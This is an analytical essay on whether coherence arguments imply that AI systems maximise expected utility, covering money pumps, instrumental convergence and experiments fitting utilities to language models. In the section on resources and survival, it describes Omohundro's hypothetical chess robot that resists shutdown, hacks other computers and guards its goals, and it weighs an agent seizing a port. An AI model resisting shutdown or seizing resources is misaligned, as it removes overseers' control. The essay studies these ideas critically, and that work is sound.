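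Yudkowsky also tries to show that people who give the usual answers to the Allais problem can be led into a sure loss. He imagines a switch with two settings, A for a certain $1 million and B for a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A, and a coin toss will determine whether the person plays. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B to a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so someone with the usual preferences pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the toss lets them play, they now prefer the certain $1 million and pay another penny to move the switch back to A.

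But a person who knew they would switch back would keep the first penny. They would still violate independence, but without suffering a sure loss. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that none of his demonstrations is a proof by mathematicians' standards.

### Thornley on agents with incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that nobody has proved step 2. He reviews the theorems that writers on AI safety cite for it. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about losses. Dutch Book arguments are, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Wald's theorem comes closest to proving step 2, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, as in the table above, where every outcome had a utility from the start.

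Completeness is the assumption that matters most to Thornley. An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have what he calls a preferential gap. We can tell which by improving one option slightly. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, they will choose the one to which we add a dollar. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when we add a dollar to the egg. An agent with such gaps violates completeness, so we cannot represent it as maximising expected utility.

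A trader seems able to exploit these gaps. Suppose the purchasing agent has no preference between A's cheap but unreliable contract and B's expensive but reliable one, and a small surcharge on A's contract would not make it prefer B's. The agent starts with A's contract. The trader offers to swap it for B's, then to swap B's for A's with the surcharge. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but if it accepts both, it ends up with a worse version of the contract it started with.

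Thornley replies that the agent's preferences do not force it to accept both trades. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up A will refuse to pay a surcharge to get it back.

Thornley proves that the policy never makes the agent act against its own preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has given up A and must now choose between B and C. The policy could make it act against a preference only if B were worse than A and C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent with foresight would not have given up A to face that choice.

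In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, one critic objects that coherence theorems do exist, and proves a small one. If an agent can put a price on every swap, and no series of swaps can leave it where it started but with less money, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepts the proof. But an agent that can price every swap already has complete preferences, as the critic acknowledges, and having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. By the end, they disagree mainly about whether earlier writers made a serious mistake or just left an assumption unstated.

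A defender of step 3 could also argue that an agent following Thornley's policy will come to look like a maximiser as it accumulates choices that bind it. This is partly right, but the ranking it seems to have will depend on the order of the offers. Suppose two copies of the purchasing agent must each choose between A with a discount and B. Neither has a preference, and the first happens to take B while the second takes A. Later, both must choose between A without the discount and B with a surcharge. The first copy takes B because it has already turned down a better version of A, and the second takes A because it has already turned down a better version of B. A forecaster who knew only that both agents avoid sure losses could not have predicted either choice.

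The axiom of continuity is a separate problem. The philosopher Adam Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate it. An agent that refuses to run any risk of some terrible outcome will pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk, or even a risk of one in a trillion. That may be strange, but it isn't a certain loss, because the penny buys a little safety.

### What would make an AI system avoid sure losses

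*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, gives three causes that push agents towards rationality. Competitors in an economy look for each other's irrational habits and take money from whoever has them. In nature, species exploit each other's weaknesses, and selection removes the animals that have them. Both pressures affect only the weaknesses that others are currently exploiting. The third cause is self-modification, because a system that can examine and rewrite itself has a reason to remove every weakness it might have, as long as this doesn't take too many resources.

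Bales thinks that making an agent's preferences consistent will often not be worth the expense. Inconsistent preferences harm the agent only if somebody knows about them, wants to exploit them and can supply the goods. Suppose that on one day in a thousand, a trader charges the purchasing agent 3 to trade round its cycle of preferences. The agent loses 0.003 a day on average, so spending 0.01 a day on checks to prevent this is not worthwhile. Consistent preferences would also not protect the agent from ordinary fraud. If it has limited time to improve itself, it may do better by learning more about shipping than by fixing its preferences.

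Some successful institutions have also remained inconsistent despite competition. Bales's example is a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, so the board's preferences form a cycle even though each member's are transitive. Companies keep voting this way, presumably because nobody exploits the cycle or because voting has other advantages.

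An agent that modifies itself to remove a cycle in its preferences also has to decide which preference to change. If the purchasing agent, which prefers C to A, builds a successor that prefers A to C, the successor will be willing to pay to exchange C for A, which is a loss by the original agent's preferences. The agent may still want the change if it expects to meet many traders, but it has to weigh the losses it would avoid against this one.

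Developers can also train an agent not to trade in circles. If the training tasks include traders who offer circular swaps, each trip round the cycle lowers the agent's score, so training will tend to remove the behaviour. Without such traders, the cycle doesn't affect the score and may survive. Even successful training might teach the agent only to refuse these particular swaps.

Bales accepts the weaker prediction that such pressures will bring advanced systems closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in situations that they often meet and in which somebody might exploit them. This prediction is closer to bounded optimality than to Savage's ideal.

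Yudkowsky has a reply that withstands most of these objections. He grants that perfect consistency is usually impossible to compute, but argues that if a machine is much more intelligent than we are, any mistakes it still makes may be too subtle for us to notice, so it will look consistent to us. This as-if claim is enough for some purposes. For example, someone planning to exploit such a machine with a money pump would be wise to assume that the plan will fail. But we can't infer the machine's goals from our inability to find its mistakes.

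### Utilities over whole histories

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection in 2018. He argued that even if step 3 is true, it implies nothing about behaviour, because every behaviour maximises some utility function.

Suppose the purchasing agent holds a contract with supplier A worth 82, and a contract with supplier B is worth 70. On each of two days, the agent can keep its contract or pay 1 to exchange it for the other supplier's. It exchanges A for B on the first day and B for A on the second.

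| First day | Second day | Final position | Utility of the final position | Utility of the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | Keep A | A, nothing paid | 82 | 0 |
| Keep A | Exchange for B | B, 1 paid | 69 | 0 |
| Exchange for B | Keep B | B, 1 paid | 69 | 0 |
| Exchange for B | Exchange for A | A, 2 paid | 80 | 1 |

If only the final position counts, the agent has wasted 2. If its utility function assigns 1 to the history in which it makes both exchanges and 0 to the others, it has done as well as possible. The same method works for any agent whose policy specifies one action in each situation. We assign 1 to every history in which the agent always follows its policy, and 0 to the rest. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. It maximises a utility function that values twitching, but nobody would expect it to seize resources.

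AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* observes that any history of behavior is consistent with the agent being coherent. Interpreters can also make any choices look coherent by redescribing the options, as with Maurice's holidays. Broome's rule would limit such redescription, but anyone who uses it to forecast what an AI system will do must assume that the system cares only about differences we find reasonable.

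Behaviour that looks self-defeating can sometimes reasonably be explained by a preference for the activity itself. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace gives the example of travellers who pay an airline to take them away and then to bring them home. They end up where they started with less money, but they wanted the trip. She replies to Shah that coherence arguments describe a pressure on agents that already have preferences. If an agent notices that its conflicting aims make it keep undoing its own work, it has a reason to change, and the change will make it pursue some of those aims more steadily. This reason doesn't apply to the twitching robot, because it has no conflicting aims.

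*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* similarly says that Shah's argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. That connection, however, depends on what the agent values.

Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because of what he assumes his characters want. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, makes three trades and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. She has made a mistake if she wants fruit, but perhaps not if she enjoys trading. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the theorems do not determine what an agent values. To predict what an AI system will do, we therefore need other evidence about its goals, such as how developers trained it. Thornley's critic similarly thinks that there are plausible arguments that advanced AI will pursue goals, but that they don't rest on coherence.

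### Resources, survival and stable goals

Omohundro's best-known illustration of step 4 is a robot that wants only to win at chess. It will resist being switched off, because it could then win no more games. It will try to break into other computers to improve its play. It will also protect its utility function, because a future version that wanted something else would play less chess. In *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro 2008), he calls such tendencies "drives" and says they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He explains in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) that they arise because most goals require physical and computational resources.

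The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some means are useful for a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad distinguishes the claim that a resource would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal from the claim that the agent will pursue that resource.

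The purchasing agent's best order is worth 82. With enough computing power to predict perfectly whether the port will be open, it could get 94, and by controlling the port it could get 100. An agent that cares only about this order would therefore give up at most 12 for any amount of computing power, and at most 18 for the port. If taking over the port required giving up more than 18, or carried a large enough risk of the factory shutting the agent down, a maximiser would leave the port alone. The chess robot is more worrying because Omohundro gives it a goal it can never complete.

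Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, examines what instrumental rationality implies about an agent's choices if we know nothing about its desires and treat them as random. He finds three biases. The first is towards choices that leave less to chance. For example, suppose the agent's utility for each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent has three options: two give a certain outcome each, and the third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. The toss is worth the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single random number, so the agent picks it about 29 per cent of the time instead of a third.

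Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later. If one path leads to a single outcome and another to a choice between two, the agent's favourite of the three outcomes is on the second path two times out of three. The remaining bias is towards keeping the agent's present desires. If they were replaced with random new ones before the later choice, that choice would be worth 0.5 on average by the agent's present desires, instead of about 0.67. Gallow finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, which include self-preservation and acquiring resources, and concludes that his results only weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

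This is a useful correction to the idea that rationality alone leads agents to seek resources. It is less reassuring about actual systems, because developers do not choose goals at random. A company that trains an agent to make money gives it a reason to want resources. Christian Tarsney concluded in 2025 that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth, but may have little predictive value unless we know something about the agent's goals, because we cannot always tell which of its options gives it more power. He thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

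Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two kinds of account he considers supports the dangerous version of the thesis. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the objection that an agent can want power without wanting it enough to destroy everybody else. Nation states, for example, seek power but may also give some weight to the welfare of foreigners. The three philosophers regard the force of instrumental convergence as an open question.

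Even the preservation of goals, which Gallow's results support, is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent does not violate instrumental rationality by abandoning a goal. Suppose the chess robot takes the means to its goal until noon, when it stops caring about chess. After that, it isn't failing to take the means to its goal, because it no longer has that goal.

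A LessWrong critic of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argued that AI systems will plausibly judge future events by their present values, roughly as people do. If the robot's utility at 11:59 depends on all the games it will ever win, letting its goal change at noon is a bad choice by its 11:59 standard. That seems right for this robot, but the conclusion depends on the robot caring about games after noon. A robot that cared only about this morning's games would have no reason to resist the change.

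### The forecast of an economic machine

In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* (2015), David Parkes and Michael Wellman described AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. They called this synthetic agent *machina economicus* and suggested that, if researchers came close enough to building it, economic theory might describe machines better than it describes people.

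They were especially interested in the rules by which AI systems would deal with one another. In one kind of auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A buyer who values the goods at 70 can do no better than bid 70. Bidding more changes the result only if somebody else has bid above 70, and then the buyer pays more than 70. In experiments, many people bid too high anyway. An economist who designed such an auction for programs could hope that they would follow the theory and bid their true values.

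The forecast has done well where designers can write down both the goal and the rules. Pluribus, a poker program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, beat professionals at six-player poker with strategies it had computed largely by playing against itself. Economists also continued to find the idea attractive. *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats maximising expected utility as a perspective that economics and AI research share.

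But the most widely used general AI systems were not developed in the way the phrase *machina economicus* suggests. Developers train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then adjust its behaviour with further training. The text includes careful calculations of expected utility as well as common mistakes about gambles. Developers never write down a utility function for the model to maximise in everything it does. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for earning money or finishing a task, but the reward is a number that the training process uses to change the model, and it does not necessarily become the model's goal. So the forecast has to be tested against the choices these models make.

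### What competence implies about world models

Jonathan Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must have learned about its environment to succeed at many tasks, and leave aside whether its preferences are consistent.

In 2024 Richens and Tom Everitt proved that if an agent does nearly as well as possible under a large enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed, that the right decision depends on the changes, and that the decision does not alter the facts that determine how well that decision turns out. The purchasing agent meets the last condition as long as its orders do not affect the port.

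In 2025 Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Everitt removed that last restriction and considered agents that pursue goals over many steps. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe. Each action has a fixed probability of leading from one state to another, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. They also assumed that the agent is competent, meaning that for any goal in a large set, up to a certain length, its success rate is at least some fixed fraction of the best possible agent's. They proved that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to these goals can estimate the probabilities of moving between states.

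The method resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's way of measuring utilities, but it measures beliefs. Suppose we tell a purchasing agent to sign one of two forms and then place ten orders with A. The agent succeeds with the first form if at most r orders arrive on time, and with the second if more than r do. Each order arrives on time with probability 0.8, independently of the others. We repeat the task with different values of r and note which form the agent signs each time.

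| r | Chance of success with the first form | Chance of success with the second form |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The best agent changes from the second form to the first when r reaches 8, so we can infer that it expects about eight orders in ten to arrive. An agent that always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best success rate must change at the same point. One that achieves only half the best rate might not change until r reaches 9, so we would learn less from it. Longer series of orders give more precise estimates. If the agent is competent only at single-step goals, we may learn nothing from the method, because such an agent can succeed without knowing the probabilities.

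This inference is better supported than the one from sure losses to utilities, because experimenters can test whether an agent succeeds at the goals they give it. The assumption is still demanding, since no actual system succeeds at every goal in a large set, and real environments are rarely fully observable or fixed. The theorem also shows only that the agent's choices contain the information. An engineer could in principle list the right response to every goal, and we could extract the same probabilities from that list, although the program using it would do no planning.

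The theorem does not determine the agent's own goals. If the purchasing agent knows how the port works, it can use that knowledge to keep the port open for the factory or to close it to a competitor. The experimenter supplies each goal and assumes that the agent pursues it, so the agent's choices reveal its beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann considered the opposite case, where the observer has to discover the goals.

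## Whether language models choose as the axioms require

Richens and his colleagues supplied their agents' goals, but researchers who study what a language model values cannot do that. Instead, they ask the model to choose between outcomes and look for a utility function that fits its answers. If they find one, the model answers as if it maximised that function. They need further experiments to find out whether the function helps to produce the answers, and whether it predicts what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences.

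### Fitting a utility function to answers

Until 2024, most experiments of this kind covered a few narrow choices, such as how to divide a budget. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so the result for each pair is a proportion. For example, a model might choose X over Y 84 per cent of the time.

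If every outcome had one fixed utility, the model would choose X either always or never. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a random-utility model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one question to the next. In their version, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each utility follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing X over Y is then

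P(X over Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If X has a mean of 1, Y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 0.84. If the means are equal, it gives one half, which counts as indifference.

A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed proportions, and the analyst tests them on pairs left out of the fit. Suppose the fitted means correctly predict the model's usual choice in 94 of 100 such pairs. Guessing would get about 50 right, so the model's answers must lie close to a single scale. This is informative because the scale is much simpler than the answers. With 500 outcomes, for example, it has only 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome, but there are 124,750 possible pairs.

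This test bears on the as-if reading. A high score means we can predict the model's answers to new questions of the same kind, but it doesn't show how the model arrives at them.

### The claim that models have value systems

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' answers fit a utility function better. They also looked for cycles in sampled sets of three outcomes, and in the largest models the probability of a cycle was below 1 per cent. A model that chose at random from each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic.

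Transitive answers give only a ranking, so the team tested expected utility separately. They estimated the utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, from the model's choices, and compared it with the expected utility calculated from the prizes. The gap was smaller in larger models. It also shrank when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as in questions about who would win an election.

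These results still concern answers to a questionnaire. Two others bear on the causal reading. In the first, the team asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, so the utilities predict more than choices between two lettered options, although the questions are still hypothetical.

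The team also trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from the numbers inside a model (its activations). In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. But a model can contain information it does not use. A model trained on millions of opinions about what is good or bad will probably encode how desirable an outcome is, just as it encodes whether a sentence is in French. To show that the model chooses on this basis, an experimenter would have to change the encoded value and see whether the choices change.

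The best-known results are the "exchange rates" between lives. For each country, the team fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people,

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

and calculated how many people from one country were worth one from another. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The logarithm makes such ratios sensitive. If a is 1 for both countries, a difference of 2.3 in b yields a ratio of ten to one, and half that difference yields a ratio of about three to one. A modest change in the fitted utilities can therefore turn an alarming exchange rate into a much milder one.

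### Wording, order and context

Critics of *Utility Engineering* doubted that the models understood the questions as the experimenters did. The standard question asks which of two states of the world the model would prefer, but does not say that choosing one rules out the other, so a model could take it as asking which piece of news is more welcome. One critic reran part of the experiment with a question that spelled out who would die under each option, and GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. A co-author of the paper replied that the utilities were stable under several other rewordings, though they changed when the model adopted a different persona. He added that the exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when the model could reason before answering.

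This exchange suggests that the models probably have a fairly stable ranking of outcomes under a standard prompt, but that the sizes of the gaps between outcomes depend on the question. Multiplying by the published exchange rates is therefore not a reliable way to predict how GPT-4o would allocate medical supplies.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that even a model's ranking of countries changes with the deployment context. To compare utilities as well as rankings, it fits a separate utility function in each context, using 50 outcomes from six domains and "no change" as the common zero point.

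The order of the options also affects which one a model chooses. Suppose a model chooses X 95 per cent of the time when X comes first and 35 per cent when it comes second. The average is 65 per cent, which the fitted function represents as a mild preference for X. But the model strongly prefers X in one order and clearly prefers Y in the other, so the average doesn't describe its choices in either order. A defender of averaging can say that the model is nearly indifferent and chooses by position because it has to answer, as a person with no preference might always say "A". This is plausible if the effect disappears whenever one option is clearly better.

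Some programs ask a language model to estimate a customer's preferences rather than state its own. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such estimates agree with one another. If a model estimates that a customer would pay $30 for a kettle and $20 for a toaster, it should also estimate that the customer would pay $10 to exchange the toaster for the kettle. The paper concludes that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' estimates. This is a reason for caution about letting a purchasing program act on a utility function built from such estimates, but it does not show that the models' own choices are inconsistent.

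### Telling noise from intransitivity

An agent whose answers vary at random will sometimes produce a cycle even if it has a fixed ranking. Suppose the purchasing agent ranks supplier A above B and B above C, and picks the better supplier in each pair 80 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, a round of three questions, one for each pair, will produce the cycle A–B–C–A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the opposite cycle with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. On average, 16 per cent of rounds will therefore contain a cycle, and these cycles are not evidence that the agent lacks a ranking.

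Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, dealt with this by testing probabilities instead of single answers against three standards. The *weak utility model* requires a single ranking that the agent follows at least half the time for every pair. The *high certainty model* requires the agent to follow its ranking at least nine times out of ten. The *general random utility model* lets the agent draw one of several rankings at random for each choice, provided that every ranking is transitive. The table applies these standards to five possible purchasing agents.

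| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Weak utility | High certainty | Several rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The agent with probabilities 0.95, 0.95 and 0.55 cannot be drawing from several transitive rankings. If A ranks above B in 95 per cent of its draws, and B above C in 95 per cent, both hold in at least 90 per cent, so the agent should choose A over C at least 90 per cent of the time, not 55. The agent with 0.60, 0.60 and 0.40 resembles the company board, because its usual choices form a cycle even though each choice could come from a consistent ranking.

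Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of short stories in which somebody violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or sanctity, and asked which violation was worse. There were seven principles, six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, which made twelve sets of choices for each model and sixty in all. Instead of asking each question many times, the researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each possible first token of its answer. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

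Of the sixty sets, 36 passed the weak test, 8 the high certainty test and 13 the test that allows several rankings. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the weak test in ten of its twelve sets and the high certainty test in six. DeepSeek passed the weak test in nine and the high certainty test in none, so its choices usually followed a ranking, but only loosely.

The models' answers have a good deal of structure, though these results may not make that obvious. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and if a model's usual choice in each pair were random, only about one set in 400 would meet the weak standard. But the structure is unstable. When the researchers reversed the order of the stories, 26 of 30 comparisons produced a different ranking or a different pattern of violations. In one of Grok's sets, a violation involving physical harm went from the worst of the seven to the second least bad. It is hard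 to see how a model that was weighing the moral principles could change its ranking so much because of the order.

The researchers also averaged each model's probabilities across all twelve sets. Four of the five models then passed both the weak test and the test that allows several rankings, and they ranked the principles in nearly the same order. Gemini was one of the four, although it had not passed the second test in any individual set. Averaging tends to pull probabilities towards one half, where that test is easiest to pass. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders before looking for cycles, which may partly explain why they found so few.

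Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, and a model's first token may differ from the answer it would give after thinking. They regard transitivity as necessary for weighing values but not sufficient, since a process with no moral content could also produce a consistent ranking. The transitivity failures they found are therefore stronger evidence against the causal reading than passes would have been for it.

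### Preferences in the probabilities of tokens

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, make more of these probabilities. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. It then turns the scores u into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ)

The temperature τ controls how random the output is. Suppose only "A" and "B" have any real chance, and "A" scores 2 higher than "B". The model answers "A" about 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 98 per cent of the time at 0.5.

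Daniel McFadden used the same formula in the 1970s to describe consumers who choose the option with the highest utility after a random disturbance is added to each utility. Economists have to estimate a consumer's utilities from purchases, but Buchanan and Foster point out that anyone with access to an open model's internals can read its scores directly. For closed models, they estimate the scores from repeated answers.

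The mathematics is correct, but it applies to every token a model produces. A model that completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris" also gives that token a high score, and nobody would call that a preference. Buchanan and Foster accept that the formula does not guarantee stable preferences, and they test whether models have them. They asked models to choose between investments described by expected return and standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. For example, one investment might return 5 per cent on average with a standard deviation of 10, and another 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20.

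The models did very well on three requirements. Their rankings were transitive, they preferred an investment that was better in both respects, and their answers changed smoothly as the numbers changed. They did worse when something irrelevant changed. If "A" and "B" describe the same investment, a model should choose each half the time, but the value a model attached to an investment could depend on its position on the list. The models also often violated a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that if a model favours A over B by three to one, adding an option worse than either leaves those odds unchanged. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the ranking of the options is fairly stable but the strength of preference is not. An as-if forecast will therefore be reliable when one option is much better and unreliable when two are close.

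A model passes their test of completeness if it answers with one of the listed options, but so would someone who cannot decide between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, as long as they named one. Mazeika and colleagues' measure of how decisive and consistent the model is does not clearly separate such a gap in preferences from indifference either. Thornley's test, which improves one option slightly, would distinguish them better. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) provides suitable material for it in 146 "ladders", each containing seven versions of an outcome in which the property that makes it worth choosing grows steadily stronger. An indifferent agent should develop a preference at the first step up the ladder, whereas one with a gap might remain undecided for several steps.

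All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models were averse to risk, to different degrees. Suppose a model values an investment at its expected return minus λ times the square of its standard deviation. It will choose the 12 per cent investment if λ is below about 2.3 and the 5 per cent one if λ is higher. Two companies' models could therefore recommend different investments to the same client while both satisfying every axiom.

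### Reasoning and the four axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models follow von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. They wrote sets of choices for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and scored each model by how often it complied. Some tasks gave the model a clear goal, while others let it have any coherent preferences. Across several model families and sizes, models that generated a chain of reasoning before answering scored consistently higher than models that answered immediately. Tak and colleagues think that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements, and that economists should not use them as stand-ins for rational agents.

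They then examined Qwen3-4B, a small open model, more closely. One type of question offered a certain $5 or a 10 per cent chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. With reasoning switched on, the model switched sharply from the certain amount to the gamble once the gamble's expected value was higher. The team also fitted a utility function of the form

u(x) = x^ρ

and found a ρ of about 1, which means that the model valued money in proportion to the amount.

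The axioms do not require an agent to maximise expected value. An agent with a ρ of 0.5 would value a certain $5 at √5, or about 2.2, and a 10% chance of $100 at 0.1 × √100 = 1. It would take the $5 without violating any axiom. So the finding that reasoning makes a model more consistent is separate from the finding that it makes the model maximise expected value. The second finding also contrasts with Buchanan and Foster's, whose models were all averse to risk. The difference may arise because Buchanan and Foster made the models answer with a single token, or because the models had learned from finance textbooks to avoid a high standard deviation. An experimenter could test these explanations by giving the same model both tasks, with and without reasoning.

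Even with reasoning, Qwen3 did not always behave like Pascal's gambler. It strongly preferred a known 50 per cent chance of winning to an unknown chance. This choice alone is consistent with Savage's axioms, because an agent may suspect that the unknown chance is below 50 per cent. Qwen3 would violate the axioms if it also preferred the known chance when the winning and losing colours were swapped.

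A reasoning model that writes out expected values raises the same doubt as the buyer with a manual, because it might have reached its answer by another route. Tak and colleagues tried to change the process by either describing an emotion in the prompt or adding a vector representing the emotion to the model's activations. A prompt describing mild fear made the model refuse every gamble. The vector had a more gradual effect. It reduced ρ below 1, and stronger vectors made the model more cautious, but the model still took more gambles when they paid better. Both methods slightly lowered the model's scores on the axioms. This is causal evidence that the model's attitude to risk depends on its internal state. But the vector represents fear, so the experiment does not show that the model contains a utility function.

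*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader but less precise picture. It combines tests from psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and the study of groups. The researchers reported that the models were highly rational overall, especially the larger ones, and that groups of models cooperated more readily than people do. The models also did better in concrete situations than in abstract ones, perhaps because they rely more on familiar examples than on a general rule.

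The benchmark's total score is hard to interpret because its tests use different standards. Several are questionnaires in which the model rates its own self-reflection or open-mindedness, but Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often violated principles they had endorsed. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, the benchmark counts betrayal as rational. A model that cares about the other player's payment could cooperate without violating any axiom. The benchmark can therefore show that models often give the answers that researchers in these fields approve of, but this is weak evidence about whether a utility function describes the models' choices.

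### Offering models what they say they prefer

If fitted utilities describe what a model wants, offering it a preferred outcome might change what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method in four domains. In three, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, which differed by the religion, nationality or animal species of those saved, and in the fourth they were political policies.

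The fitted utilities predicted the choices that the researchers had held back about as well as a user of the as-if reading could expect. Across the 28 combinations of model and domain, their accuracy averaged 94.4 per cent and was never below 88.9 per cent.

The researchers then gave the models four kinds of writing task: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. They presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which did not see what the sponsor had promised, judged which text was better in each of the 8,400 pairs, comparing each pair in both orders.

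The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance. No model did reliably better on any task. But a lack of effect could mean that the models always write equally well, or that the judges cannot tell the difference, so Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons with the same tasks and judging method.

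| Text whose wins the researchers counted | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome promised | Less preferred outcome promised | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Model urged to do its best | No such encouragement | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class" | Model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome promised | No outcome promised | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

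Urging the model to do its best improved the result in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It also made essays 17 words longer on average, with more rare words, whereas promising a preferred outcome added less than one word. So the models can write better than they normally do, and the judges can detect the improvement.

Zhou and Ackerman also considered whether the promised outcomes were too similar in value. Pairs with a larger gap in utility showed no larger effect, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not produce better work than a competition with no prize. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference either.

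This is the clearest case so far of a utility function that fits a model's answers without evidence that it moves the model to act. On the causal reading, a utility should affect every choice in which the outcome is at stake, including how much effort to make. One reply is that the models may not have believed that a sponsor would save anyone because of an essay. If a model thinks that winning will change nothing, even a large utility gives it no reason to try. The models did write worse when the promised outcome was harmful, which shows that they took the promise into account. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the effect may come from that training. They did not place these causes on each model's own utility scale, which would help to show whether the harmful causes had an effect because the model ranked them so low.

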